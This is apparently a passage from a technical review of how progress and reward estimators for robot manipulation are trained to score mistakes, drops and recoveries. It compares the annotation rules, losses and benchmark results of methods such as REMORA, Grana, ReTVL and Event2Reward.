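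This target scores the recovery sensibly. The trip with the drill looks like the normal start of the next subtask, but it gets no credit because the hole is empty. The regrasp and second insertion get a full subtask's credit. Cao and colleagues don't say whether a human operator or a policy controlled the robot in this run.

The rule still bases credit for an interrupted attempt on elapsed time, so an attempt that fails after 4.5 seconds reaches 0.475 and one that fails after 20 seconds reaches 0.95, even if the slower robot had only just picked up the screw. The ceiling and the shortest time are also specific to screw insertion, so other subtasks presumably need their own measurements.

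A more serious problem is the assumption that finished subtasks stay finished. If the subtasks for the cup task are "grasp the cup" and "put it on the shelf", dropping the cup on the way to the shelf resets the target to 1/2, even though the cup is back on the table and the grasp is undone. If the whole task is a single subtask, the target goes to 0. True progress after the drop was 0.2 in the worked example. How far the target falls after a drop therefore depends heavily on how finely someone has divided the task.

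### Adding up steps forwards and backwards

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) don't use subtasks. They argue that people disagree about numerical progress scores because "progress" is subjective. Their annotators instead compare two moments and label the change +1 if the task advanced, 0 if little changed, and −1 if it moved away from the goal or went wrong. The estimator learns to predict these labels from frames one second apart, and a separate output recognises when the task is complete. Adding up the labels, with completion fixed at 1, gives a score for the whole run.

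In a published towel-folding run, a single −1 label lowers the score from 86.15% (56/65) to 84.62% (55/65). Each label therefore apparently counts for 1/65 of the task, and a second of regression cancels a second of progress. The penalty for a mistake then depends on how long it lasts, as it does for REMORA.

Cao and colleagues object that this method lowers the curve only gradually after the screw slips and keeps it close to its earlier value, although a long regression could also push it below 6/9. The table shows all three rules applied to the dropped screw, assuming a four-minute run with nine equal subtasks, no other errors, and one ARM label per second. In the last column, ARM's annotators label the remaining 18 seconds of the failure as 0.

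| Rule | Cost if annotators mark all 19 seconds of the failure | Cost if they mark only the first second |
|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.51 subtasks | 0.03 subtasks |
| ARM | 0.85 subtasks | 0.04 subtasks |
| Grana | 0.88 subtasks | 0.88 subtasks |

If annotators mark the whole failure, the rules give reasonably similar targets, although REMORA's falls to 5.7 subtasks even though six are finished. If they mark only the slip, the drop almost disappears from the REMORA and ARM targets. Grana's target still falls to 6/9, but it then rises during the trip with the drill, and local progress reaches about 0.65 before the robot has regrasped the screw. The instructions to annotators may therefore affect the targets as much as the formula does.

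Other rules penalize every retry equally. In *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark that tests policies on real robots, human graders award up to 10 progress points per run and deduct half a point for each retry, whether the robot dropped something or just closed its gripper in the wrong place. The deduction is meant for comparing policies rather than training estimators, and it favors smooth execution. A policy that succeeds after many retries can score very low.

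### Setbacks that the robot needs

The −1 in the towel run raises a further difficulty, because the robot was making what Mao and colleagues describe as a necessary adjustment to the towel's edge before the final fold. They treat the drop in the score as correct because the adjustment temporarily moved the towel further from its final shape.

*GR-RL* (2025), from ByteDance's research group Seed, reports the opposite response in a shoe-lacing task. The score rises sharply when the robot deliberately puts down the lace to adjust its grip. The score from an estimator trained on time labels stays almost flat during the same adjustment.

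GR-RL uses annotations differently. Annotators mark only the moments when a human operator retries a step, and each mark creates an additional failed run that ends there. For instance, a successful 60-second run with a retry at 25 seconds yields one 60-second success and one 25-second failure. The value function that produces the score learns from these runs, with a positive reward at the end of each success and zero at the end of each failure. No one specifies how far the score should fall after a mistake. It falls if the situation after the mistake resembles the ends of failed runs more than the situation before it did.

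This seems the better way to treat deliberate regrasps when training a policy. A robot that puts down a badly held lace is further from the finished arrangement but more likely to succeed, so a policy should not learn to avoid that action. The score still depends on human choices, because each retry that a person marks adds a failed run to the data. *GR-RL* illustrates the effect with individual plots, so it is unclear how reliably the score rises during useful setbacks.

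### How much work the annotations take

Cao and colleagues compared four ways of annotating 100 recordings. Twelve annotators each labelled every recording once, and two other reviewers assessed each annotation. Acceptance is the share of annotations that followed the instructions without needing revision.

| What annotators provide | Acceptance | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|---|
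| Numerical progress scores | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| Intervals of suboptimal or regressed execution | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| Subtask boundaries | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Boundaries and intervals | 0.90 | 1.5 |

The combined method took 42% less time than direct scoring. Labelling 15 recordings of a four-minute assembly would take about an hour and a half, compared with more than two and a half hours for direct scoring. Adding the intervals to plain subtask boundaries takes an extra 0.4 minutes per minute of video, which is fairly little given that boundaries alone give no information about a failure inside a subtask.

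Acceptance measures whether annotators followed the instructions, not whether they agreed with each other. Two annotators could both follow the instructions and still mark the start of a regression two seconds apart. The higher acceptance may also just mean that the instructions for direct scoring were harder to follow.

Mao and colleagues' study with five annotators supports the same conclusion. An annotator labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the three labels, compared with 100 when marking subtask boundaries. Mao and colleagues measured speed and the quality of the resulting curves, not agreement between annotators. Oddly, marking boundaries was the slower method here but the fastest in Cao and colleagues' study. The towel task has eight subtasks in about 74 seconds, so finding the exact boundaries may take longer than in a slow assembly.

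### Retraining Robometer on the new targets

Better targets could improve an estimator without any change to its design. Cao and colleagues tested this with Robometer, whose score rarely fell before retries in Qin and colleagues' test. Its original training, described in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), uses progress labels based on time for expert runs and decreasing labels for rewound video. Liang and colleagues give failed runs no progress labels because they consider progress ill-defined in those runs.

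Cao and colleagues compared the released Robometer with versions trained on its original targets and on Grana's targets, using test episodes of airplane and toy-car assembly. They used two measures that depend on the order of the scores, not their exact values.

Annotators mark moments of good and bad execution within each subtask. Q-Rank pairs every good moment with every bad moment from the same subtask in a different episode, and is the percentage of pairs in which the good moment has the higher score. Random scores get 50% on average.

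Down–Up is the percentage of marked failures, among those the robot later repaired, in which the score falls and then rises. A failure counts if the lowest score in the first three seconds after it began is below both the last score before the failure and the score at a later moment of good execution, by any amount.

A score that never decreases gets 0% on Down–Up, but random scores do surprisingly well. If the three-second window contains $k$ scores, the calculation involves $k + 2$ scores in total, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. The lowest one therefore falls inside the window with probability

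$$\frac{k}{k+2}.$$

With about one score per second, $k$ is 3 and random scores pass the test 60% of the time. With ten scores per second, they would pass 94% of the time. Cao and colleagues therefore also report Q-Rank.

| Version of Robometer | Q-Rank, airplane | Down–Up, airplane | Q-Rank, car | Down–Up, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 69.0 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 68.5 |
| Trained on original targets | 63.9 | 59.7 | 76.0 | 49.3 |
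| Trained on Grana's targets | 83.8 | 70.2 | 87.0 | 84.9 |
| Random scores | 50 | about 60 | 50 | about 60 |

Grana's targets gave the best results on all four measures. They added 11 to 20 points on Q-Rank and 11 to 36 points on Down–Up over the version trained on the original targets. That version's Down–Up score was no better than random on either task. This is the most useful comparison because the released model may not have been trained on these assemblies.

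This is good evidence that the targets were part of Robometer's problem, but it is less clear that changing them solved it. On airplane assembly, a Down–Up of 70 is only ten points above random, and the measure ignores the size of each fall. The Q-Rank pairs for each task involve only 12 bad moments. If the pairs are spread evenly among them, each one affects about eight points, so the 11-point gain on car assembly could come from one or two moments.

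### Small errors and what they measure

Grana predicts its targets more accurately than the models Cao and colleagues compared it with. On 50 tasks it had not trained on, its root mean squared error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next-best model, Robometer, scored 0.227. The table shows errors on the two long assemblies after training on 15 or 100 labelled runs. These errors are in subtasks, so 0.3 means three tenths of one subtask. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as a version of SARM for many tasks. That model normally learns a countdown, but here all models learned from the same constructed targets.

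| Estimator | Airplane, 15 runs | Airplane, 100 runs | Car, 15 runs | Car, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.658 | 0.549 |
| SARM2 | 0.498 | 0.461 | 0.629 | 0.472 |
| Grana | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.394 | 0.319 |

Pretraining on 200 mostly short tasks accounts for part of Grana's advantage. Without it, the error on airplane assembly with 15 runs was 0.382. Dividing the task into subtasks also helped. A version without pretraining that predicted whole-task progress directly had an error of 0.462.

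An estimator can have an average error this low and still miss a drop completely. Suppose an estimator followed the airplane target perfectly, except that it held its score at 6.88 subtasks from the moment the screw slipped until the screw was in place. For a run of three to five minutes, its average error would be 0.24 to 0.31 subtasks, about the same as Grana's.

Grana may also miss drops because it chooses the wrong subtask. If the drill in the robot's gripper led Grana to choose "tighten the screw", the score would be at least 7/9, and Grana would treat losing the screw as finishing the insertion. On car assembly, Grana chose the correct subtask 69% of the time before any training on the task and 95% after training on 15 runs. Cao and colleagues do not report how often it chose correctly during failures.

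A more basic objection is that these targets are conventions. No measurement shows that losing the screw sets progress back by 0.88 subtasks rather than 0.51, so a low error shows only that an estimator has learned to reproduce a particular rule. REMORA's comparison with SARM has the same limitation, since both learned from the same targets. Wang, Niu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their targets an "annotation-based proxy". ARM's mean squared error of 0.0014, compared with 0.0059 for SARM, is probably even less informative, because the reference curve appears to follow ARM's own labels.

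The objection is weaker for the direction of the score, which is much more certain than the amounts. Q-Rank and Down–Up depend only on the order of the scores, so Robometer's improvement on them can't be dismissed as agreement with an arbitrary formula. But the exact amounts matter to a policy that learns from the differences between successive scores. Cao and colleagues found that estimators with lower errors led to equal or better policies on two tasks, but those errors were all measured against the same rule.

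A better test would be to train the same estimator separately on targets from each of several rules, use each version to train a policy, and compare the policies. The ReSTEP dataset would suit this test because Wang, Niu and colleagues plan to release the original subtask and error marks, which other researchers could convert into targets using their own rules.

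## Learning from comparisons around an error

Some developers train estimators on comparisons because whether progress rose or fell is much more certain than by how much. The annotations specify only which of two moments in a run should score higher, and the estimator learns the numerical scores during training.

However, comparisons do not set a scale for the scores. Scores of 0.003 and 0.002 satisfy the same comparison as scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The two methods that use comparisons most directly, ReTVL and Event2Reward, therefore combine them with time labels.

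### One mark for each retry

Qin and colleagues trained the estimator ReTVL on a human operator's retries. Each retry needs only one mark, at the moment $r$ when the operator starts the correction. Annotators agree closely on this moment, and marking a run takes about 43 seconds.

The training data has five frames per second, and each mark defines three windows:

- The window before the retry runs from 2.4 to 0.4 seconds before $r$.
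- The window near the retry covers 0.2 seconds on either side of $r$.
- The window after the retry runs from 0.4 to 2.4 seconds after $r$.

Training then uses pairs of moments from these windows. Moments before and after the retry should score higher than moments near it. Within the window before the retry, earlier moments should score higher, and within the window after it, later moments should. The scores should therefore form a V with its lowest point at the mark.

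Let $V_+$ be the score of the moment that should be higher and $V_-$ the score of the other. The loss for the pair is

$$-\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V_+ - V_-}{0.1}\right), \qquad w = e^{-d/6},$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $d$ is the number of frames between the higher-scoring moment and $r$. Leaving out the weight $w$, the loss is 1.31 if the scores are in the wrong order by 0.1, 0.69 if they are equal, 0.31 if they are in the right order by 0.1, and 0.05 if they are in the right order by 0.3. Wider gaps therefore bring smaller and smaller benefits, but no particular gap is the correct one.

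A comparison's weight falls from 0.72 for a moment two frames from the mark to 0.14 for one twelve frames away. Qin and colleagues use these soft weights because exactly when a retry starts and ends is uncertain, which makes comparisons farther from the mark more likely to be wrong.

Outside the windows, frames of successful runs keep their time labels, and the final frames of failed runs get a label of 0. The comparison loss counts three times as much as the loss on these labels.

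### Where the V shape fits and where it doesn't

The V shape fits a dropped cup less well than a fumbled grasp that the operator corrects at once. Suppose the robot drops the cup at 8 seconds, turns back at 10 and regrasps it at 14. The window before the retry runs from 7.6 to 9.6 seconds, so under the V shape the score should keep falling after 9 seconds, although the cup is already on the table and no more progress is being lost. In the window after the retry, from 10.4 to 12.4 seconds, the score should rise while the gripper is still empty.

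ReTVL therefore learns to reward the robot for turning back, not specifically for regrasping the cup. This is fine if the correction works, but every correction marked in the training data succeeded, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that unsuccessful ones may not follow the V shape. The estimators in *RoboValue* often raised their scores after failed corrections, and there seems to be a real risk that ReTVL would do the same.

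The time labels around the windows also limit how much the error can reduce the run's overall progress score. In the 20-second run, the last label before the windows is 0.37 (at 7.4 seconds) and the first one after them is 0.63 (at 12.6 seconds). If an estimator fitted both labels, its estimate would have to rise more after the retry than it fell before it. The net gain over the drop and recovery would be 0.26, the same as for steady progress over those 5.2 seconds. Clean runs could correct this by giving the same states more accurate labels, but few of ReTVL's training runs were clean.

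### Why lowering the targets worked less well

Qin and colleagues tested an alternative that keeps numerical targets but lowers them around each retry. They also tested versions that lacked the soft weights or the time labels. They used the same measures as in their comparison of existing estimators.

| Version | VOC | Outcome accuracy | Drop AUC | Drop probability | Fall before retry | Rise after retry |
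|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReTVL | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.874 | 0.740 | 0.967 |
| Lowered targets, no comparisons | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.836 | 0.486 | 0.742 |
| No soft weights | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.874 | 0.707 | 0.971 |
| No time or outcome labels | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.789 | 0.959 |

With lowered targets, the score fell before fewer than half of the retries. Drop probability hardly changed while Drop AUC was much lower, so the estimator still produced drops, but often in the wrong places. Qin and colleagues suggest that it fitted the numerical pattern in the training runs without learning what a mistake looks like.

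The variation between runs probably makes this harder. Suppose the same bad grasp happens 30% of the way through one run and 60% through another, and the targets dip by 0.1 each time. The targets at the bad grasp are then 0.2 and 0.5, a difference three times as large as the dip the estimator has to detect. A comparison within one run avoids this variation because both moments share the same overall pace.

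Numerical targets may still work, since Robometer's scores fell and rebounded more often when Cao and colleagues retrained it on Grana's targets. Those targets can fall by most of a subtask's progress when the robot drops something, which should be easier to learn than a small dip. The comparison loss may also have directed more of the training towards retries. The version with comparisons again does better on the fall and rise measures.

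Removing the soft weights barely changed the local measures but lowered VOC, probably because full-strength comparisons at the edges of the windows conflict with the neighboring time labels. Without time and outcome labels, the score fell before slightly more retries than in the full version. The labels therefore seem to reduce sensitivity to mistakes somewhat while making the order over the whole run more reliable.

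### Comparing task states instead of moments

Nie and colleagues base Event2Reward's comparisons on events that affect the task's progress. Annotators first identify a reference state, such as the gripper holding the cup just before the cup slips. They then mark the part of the run where progress stalls or falls and, if the robot recovers, when it restores the reference state.

Four kinds of event together make up half of the examples in the main training stage that uses them, and the other half come from successes without such events. The last column shows each kind's share of all the examples in that stage.

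| Event | What the score should do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Stay within 0.02 of the reference | 11.3% |
| Regression with recovery | Be lower during the loss than before it and after the recovery | 3.5% |
| No further progress before the recording ends | Not exceed the reference | 23.5% |
| Regression without recovery | Fall at least 0.1 below the reference | 11.7% |

For a regression with recovery, let $p_a$ be the score just before the loss, $p_r$ the score at the recovered state, and $p_t$ the score at some moment in between. The loss is

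$$\ell(t) = \big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The margin $m$ is 0.1, or half of the lower reference score if that is smaller.

Suppose the estimator scores the cup at 0.80 just before the drop, 0.65 on the table and 0.70 once the robot has regrasped and lifted it. The lower reference is 0.70, so the score for the cup on the table should be at most 0.60. The actual score is 0.05 too high, giving a loss of 0.0025. Any score from 0 to 0.60 would give a loss of 0, so the loss doesn't determine whether the drop is scored as a small or a large setback.

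Event2Reward uses time labels only for successful runs without events. A run with a drop and a recovery contributes comparisons but no time labels, so the delay does not count as progress, whereas it can in ReTVL.

### How reliable the event annotations are

About two thirds of the 72,592 annotated recordings come from RoboChallenge, RoboArena and AutoEval, which all test policies, so policies made many of the mistakes and recoveries. Failures make up 65% of the annotated runs.

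GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, annotated each run in two passes, first looking for possible events and then examining the frames around them more closely. A person annotated the same run without seeing the model's answer. The 87.56% agreement mentioned earlier is between these two annotations, for the 8,146 RoboArena runs.

A third reviewer examined 1,370 of these runs because the human and machine annotations conflicted over events or their boundaries, or because information was missing. The reviewer supported the human annotation in 1,079 cases and the machine annotation in 230. Both needed changes in 47 cases, and 14 remained unresolved. Auditors also checked 800 of the remaining 6,776 runs and revised the annotations for 26.

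The categories are therefore fairly reliable after review, although the model alone would have made noticeably more mistakes than the human annotators. The timing is less certain, because two annotations could place a boundary almost a tenth of a run apart (nearly two seconds in the 20-second cup run) without triggering a review. This matters less for Event2Reward than it would for REMORA's targets, because the length of an event does not determine how far the score should fall. But a misplaced boundary could still make a frame with the cup in the gripper count as part of the loss.

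### Local comparisons against time labels and outcomes

Nie and colleagues then tested whether these comparisons help a policy learn. They used four tasks from LIBERO-10, a suite of longer household tasks in the LIBERO simulator. All the estimators they trained for this test started from the same checkpoint, trained on time labels from 2,000 clean successes, and each received 2,000 further updates. The additional data for comparisons came from 839 successful runs with events and 1,720 failed runs by a π0 policy acting by itself.

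Each estimator supplied rewards while a small network learned to correct the actions of a fixed π0.5 policy. The table gives the area under the learning curve (AUC), averaged over the four tasks, with the standard deviation across five training runs. AUC is the policy's average success rate over about 1.2 million simulator steps, so a policy that improves sooner has a higher AUC even if its final success rate is the same.

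| Source of the reward | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Task success only | 14.9 ± 8.1 |
| Released Robometer | 20.8 ± 11.9 |
| Time labels | 19.6 ± 10.1 |
| Time labels and whole-run preferences | 19.4 ± 14.3 |
| Time labels, with event data sampled but its loss switched off | 19.1 ± 7.6 |
| Local comparisons only | 8.3 ± 7.9 |
| Time labels and local comparisons | 36.7 ± 7.8 |

Adding local comparisons nearly doubled the AUC. The version with the loss switched off rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the gain came from changing the mix of training data. The combined version also had the highest mean on each of the four tasks, though it led Robometer by only two points on one of them.

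The standard deviations are large, but variation among the five policy runs alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 17 points. The standard deviations don't capture all the uncertainty, because every run in the same table row used the same trained estimator. Training each estimator several times would show how much of the difference depends on a lucky checkpoint.

The test also doesn't isolate recoveries. Local comparisons cover stalls and failures too, and regressions with recovery make up only about 7% of the event examples in the main training stage. The gain could come mostly from the estimator no longer raising its score while the robot is stuck.

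In a separate experiment on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, Nie and colleagues measured how much the large collection of rollouts contributes. Both versions of the estimator learned from examples of the target tasks, including annotated events, but only one had first trained on the collection. That training raised the AUC from 29.7% to 33.1% with about 20 example runs per task, and from 27.2% to 31.3% with about four. These gains are much smaller than 17 points, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself. A few annotated mistakes on the task at hand may therefore matter more than tens of thousands from elsewhere. For the real-robot tasks, annotating five imperfect runs took only about one minute.

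### Why comparisons alone flatten the scores

Local comparisons without time labels gave the lowest AUC, even below the reward for task success. To find out why, Nie and colleagues checked how well each estimator's scores matched the comparisons on new runs. In 46 simulated runs where the robot lost progress and never regained it, they compared the score before the loss with 16 later scores. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each of 103 runs.

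| Training | Comparisons satisfied | Average range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 41.62% | 0.5928 |
| Time labels and whole-run preferences | 48.57% | 0.5676 |
| Local comparisons only | 58.86% | 0.0021 |
| Time labels and local comparisons | 54.47% | 0.5097 |

The estimator trained only on comparisons put the most pairs in the right order, but its scores all lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. In one failed run, it got 15 of 16 comparisons right with scores between 0.0013 and 0.0036. If a policy were rewarded by the changes in such a score, a drop would barely affect it.

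The loss itself probably explains the collapse. Each comparison between two moments holds the reference score fixed and adjusts only the other score. Three of the four kinds of event can only lower that score. A stall can raise it, but only back towards its reference. Because nothing keeps the scores of successful states high, all the scores can fall towards zero, where the penalties for stalls and for no further progress almost disappear. The margin for a regression with recovery shrinks too, because it is at most half of the reference score.

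ReTVL's loss raises one score and lowers the other, so it doesn't have this downward drift. The ReTVL version without time or outcome labels had a VOC of 0.929, but its scores could still be somewhat compressed, because VOC depends only on their order.

A score that hardly changes should work about as well as no additional reward, so the AUC of 8.3%, compared with 14.9% for task success only, is lower than expected from the collapse alone. However, five runs per task are too few to show that the comparisons did harm. Multiplying the collapsed scores by a large constant might recover some of their value, but it would magnify any noise, and Nie and colleagues did not try it.

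The share of satisfied comparisons is less impressive than the AUC. Scores unrelated to progress would satisfy about half of the comparisons, so the combined version is only slightly better than chance at recognising a lasting loss. The estimator trained on time labels is worse than chance, presumably because its score tends to rise during the run. Avoiding that false rise may be enough to help a policy. The diagnostic also doesn't measure recoveries, since none of the 46 robots regained what they had lost.

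### Ranking and grading whole runs

Comparing entire runs requires much less annotation, because developers often already know which runs succeeded. Liang and colleagues train Robometer this way, in addition to using time labels. The model sees eight frames from each of two runs and predicts which run better completes the instruction. Both runs have the same number of frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. The pairs come from three sources:

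- a success and a failure on the same task, or two runs with different known amounts of progress
- a run that matches the instruction and one that belongs to another task
- a normal clip and a version of it that includes reversed playback

They tested each addition on 976 recordings from three institutions. The table shows how well the final scores ranked failed, suboptimal and successful runs (1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation), and the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures.

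| Training | Order of outcomes | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed runs | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.64 | 0.32 |

This is good evidence that whole-run comparisons improve the final score, but the comparisons provide much less information about a recovery. Suppose the training data contain three runs with a cup: one clean, one with a drop and a recovery, and one in which the cup stays on the table. An annotator could rank them in that order. But the ranking doesn't show when the drop happened, so a score that rises steadily to 0.9 in the recovered run would fit it just as well as one that falls at 8 seconds and rebounds.

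Robometer's rule for choosing pairs may not separate the recovered run from the clean one. If both count as expert demonstrations, both end with a progress of 1, so there is no difference in outcome to compare. The recovered run would also be labeled by time, so the drop would count as progress.

Nie and colleagues tested this limitation directly. Their estimator with whole-run preferences picked the successful run in 95.0% of comparisons on new runs, averaged over ten tasks, but it helped the policy no more than time labels alone. One reason is that the estimator predicts preferences and progress through separate outputs, and only the progress score enters the reward. Some of the learning seems to carry over to the progress score, since the share of satisfied local comparisons rose from 41.62% to 48.57%.

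Their version used only pairs of successes and failures, so it did not fully test Robometer's method. Liang and colleagues also add reversed clips, whose falling progress labels indicate where progress is lost. In Liang and colleagues' experiments on two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with comparisons than without them. In one published example, Robometer's score rises as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder, then drops sharply when the marker falls. That run ends in failure, so it shows that the score can fall after a real drop but not that it rises again after a regrasp.

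RoboReward's grades from 1 to 5 have a similar limitation. If the grade reflects only how much of the task the robot completed, a recovered run deserves the same 5 as a clean one. If the grader deducts a point for the drop, the recovered run gets a 4, but that grade applies to all 20 seconds. Grading longer and longer portions of the run can give a score over time, but in the marker example, RoboReward's score stays high after the drop.

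### Four rules applied to three mistakes

The table compares the annotation rules for four estimators. It shows what each estimator should learn if annotators follow its rule, which may differ from how the estimator scores a new run.

| Rule | Missed first grasp | Misaligned part still in the gripper | Dropped object |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | Falls, because an empty grasp is an error | Falls if annotators mark it as an error, otherwise keeps rising | Falls for as long as the marked error lasts, then rises |
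| Grana | Rises very slowly | Rises very slowly | Current subtask goes back to zero, earlier ones keep their credit |
| ReTVL | Falls until the correction starts, then rises | Same, if the operator corrects it promptly | Same, if the object stays within reach |
| Event2Reward | Stays about level if the task stalls | Stays about level if the task stalls | Falls below the earlier state and, if the robot repairs the loss, below the recovered state |

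Two of these entries need interpretation. REMORA, by Wang, Niu and colleagues, has no separate rule for a misaligned part. Under Cao and colleagues' definitions, a missed first grasp fits "suboptimal" better than "regressed", because the robot had not yet gained anything it could lose.

The rules differ most clearly on the missed first grasp. Suppose the score has been rising by 0.05 per second, and the robot then spends two seconds on a failed grasp. REMORA's target would fall by 0.10 if annotators marked both seconds as an error, while Grana's would rise by about 0.005. Event2Reward's score should stay within 0.02 of its earlier value. ReTVL's score should fall, but its rule doesn't specify by how much.

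The rules in Event2Reward and Grana are closer to the definition of a stall. The other two rules can still be useful for finding actions that a policy shouldn't copy, because a failed grasp wastes time and a falling score marks it more clearly than a flat one. But a score that has fallen must rise again, and under ReTVL's rule it rises at the start of each new attempt. A robot that keeps missing could collect a small gain with each retry.

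ReTVL can also miss part of a long error. If a robot pushes a misaligned plug against the rim of a socket for five seconds before pulling back, the retry mark comes at the end of the push. The window covers only the 2.4 seconds before the retry, so roughly the first half of the push keeps its rising time labels. Grana and Event2Reward can cover the whole push if annotators notice that the plug isn't going in.

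All four rules lower the score after a drop, but they differ on when it should rise again. ReTVL's comparisons require a rise as soon as the robot turns back, at 10 seconds in the cup example. REMORA's target starts to rise when the marked error ends, which could be as soon as the cup has landed. Grana starts a new attempt after the regressed interval, which in its screw example lasts until the robot is about to regrasp the screw. Event2Reward requires only that the recovered state score higher than the loss, and doesn't specify how the score should change between them.

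These differences also affect whether developers can reuse each other's annotations. REMORA's dataset, ReSTEP, marks both empty grasps and drops as error frames. To train an estimator on ReSTEP's runs using Event2Reward's rule, someone would first have to go through the 418 error intervals and separate the drops from the empty grasps.

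## How execution history changes the score after an error

An estimator has to detect from its images whether an error has happened, whichever rule supplies its training targets. One image may not be enough, because the scene can look the same before a first grasp and after a drop, or on the first and third passes of a repeated action.

A record of earlier events should change the estimator's score only if it contains information about the task that the current image doesn't show.

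| What the camera shows | Two possible histories | Should the score differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Open gripper above an upright cup | No grasp yet, or a drop | No, the same work remains |
| Closed gripper, with the arm hiding the cup | A firm grip, or a slip a moment ago | Yes |
| Block above its pegs, in a task with several insertions | Two successful insertions, or two failed attempts at the first | Yes |
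| Medicine bottle in its bin | No scan yet, or a drop after the scan | Yes, the scan still counts |

In the worked example, true progress is 0.2 at 2 seconds and again at 9 seconds, after the robot drops the cup. If an estimator scores the later moment higher because the robot has already carried the cup once, it is counting progress that the drop undid.

The last row comes from the bottle task in ReSTEP, where the robot grasps a bottle, turns it until a camera can read its QR code, and puts it in a basket. If one scan is enough and the robot drops the bottle after the scan, the score should lose the credit for the grasp but keep the credit for the scan.

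*ProgressCompass* (2026) calls the missing information "context" and distinguishes it from the history itself. For a task $x$ with current observation $o_t$, true progress $p_t$ and context $c_t$,

$$f(o_t \mid x) \neq p_t, \qquad f(o_t \mid x, c_t) = p_t.$$

The context is a fact extracted from the history, such as "two insertions have succeeded". According to *ProgressCompass*, current estimators don't extract such facts on their own, even when they receive the whole history. This fits the results in *RoboValue*, where Robometer and RynnValue do poorly on memory even though both receive earlier frames.

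### REMORA's visual memory

REMORA, the estimator by Wang and colleagues, compresses the past into eight memory slots for each camera. Each slot is a list of numbers that the model updates as new frames arrive:

1. The slots from the previous step, $M_{t-1}$, draw information from the new image. Adding this information to the old slots gives a candidate memory $C_t$.
2. A small network compares the old slots with the candidate, takes into account how many frames have passed, and outputs a gate $G_t$ between 0 and 1 for every number. The new memory is
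$$M_t = \operatorname{LN}\big((1-G_t)\odot M_{t-1} + G_t \odot C_t\big),$$
where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and LN rescales the result. A gate near 0 keeps the old content, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate.
3. The features of the current image draw information back from the updated memory.
4. A pretrained VLA combines these features with the instruction and the robot's joint state, and outputs probabilities for 201 progress values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.005.
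5. From the peaks of this distribution, REMORA selects the one closest to its previous estimate.

During training, the memory passes from frame to frame, but the error signal is not sent back through it. The model therefore learns to store what helps with the current prediction. Training does not directly reward storing information that will only matter ten seconds later, although information that helps now may often help later too.

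The training targets also affect what the memory learns. If annotators mark only the one second in which the cup falls, REMORA's target is still about 0.51 at 9 seconds, compared with 0.20 at 2 seconds, although the physical states are nearly the same. The estimator therefore needs memory to reproduce a difference that comes from the labelling rule. A low error on such targets doesn't necessarily mean that memory has made its progress estimates more accurate.

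### Averages and peaks

Suppose the arm partly hides the cup after the slip at 8 seconds. The estimator then has two plausible progress values, 0.80 if the robot still holds the cup and 0.20 if the cup is on the table. The invented probabilities below shift as the view improves. In the last column, a peak counts only if it has at least 5% of the probability.

| Time | Probability of 0.80 | Probability of 0.20 | Average | Median | Nearest peak |
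|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 8 s | 95% | 5% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8.5 s | 55% | 45% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 s | 30% | 70% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9.5 s | 10% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 s | 2% | 98% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The average at 8.5 seconds is 0.53, which would normally mean that the robot is holding the cup about a fifth of the way to the shelf. Neither possibility matches that. But the average minimises the expected squared error, and it starts to fall as soon as the evidence shifts. Event2Reward (Nie et al.) uses it.

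The median takes one of the two values and switches whenever the balance of probability crosses 50%. If the probabilities hover around that point, the score jumps between 0.80 and 0.20, and a learner receives false drops and false recoveries. The nearest-peak rule prevents this by keeping the earlier value as long as it still has some probability.

However, the rule registers the drop late. In the table, it does so a second after the median, although the estimator already gives the drop a probability of 90% at 9.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues don't specify how much probability a peak needs, and a lower threshold would lengthen the delay. If the estimate falls to 0.20 by mistake, the rule could also keep the score low after the cup is clearly back in the gripper, as long as a small peak remains at 0.20.

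This may rarely matter with REMORA's targets because they change gradually, so the correct peak should slide down and the rule can follow it. Grana's targets would be a much harder test because they can fall by most of a subtask at once.

### What peak selection improved

Wang and colleagues compared the nearest-peak rule with the median of the same predicted distributions, so their results don't test the problem with averages. The table also includes SARM, which learned from the same targets. Errors are in hundredths of the full progress scale. Curvature, in thousandths, measures how much the score's change from one frame to the next differs from the change before it, so lower curvature means a smoother score.

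| Task and estimator | Mean error | Rank correlation | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles, REMORA with nearest peak | 3.31 | 0.959 | 5.7 |
| Bottles, REMORA with median | 6.04 | 0.870 | 7.0 |
| Bottles, SARM | 3.47 | 0.978 | 16.6 |
| Parcels, REMORA with nearest peak | 1.10 | 0.999 | 4.2 |
| Parcels, REMORA with median | 1.09 | 0.999 | 3.9 |
| Parcels, SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 12.9 |

Peak selection reduced the error by 45% on bottles but made almost no difference on parcels. Wang and colleagues link this difference to mistakes, which occurred in 25 of the 120 bottle test runs and only one of the 196 parcel runs. Human operators made some of the bottle mistakes, and a policy working with human corrections made the rest.

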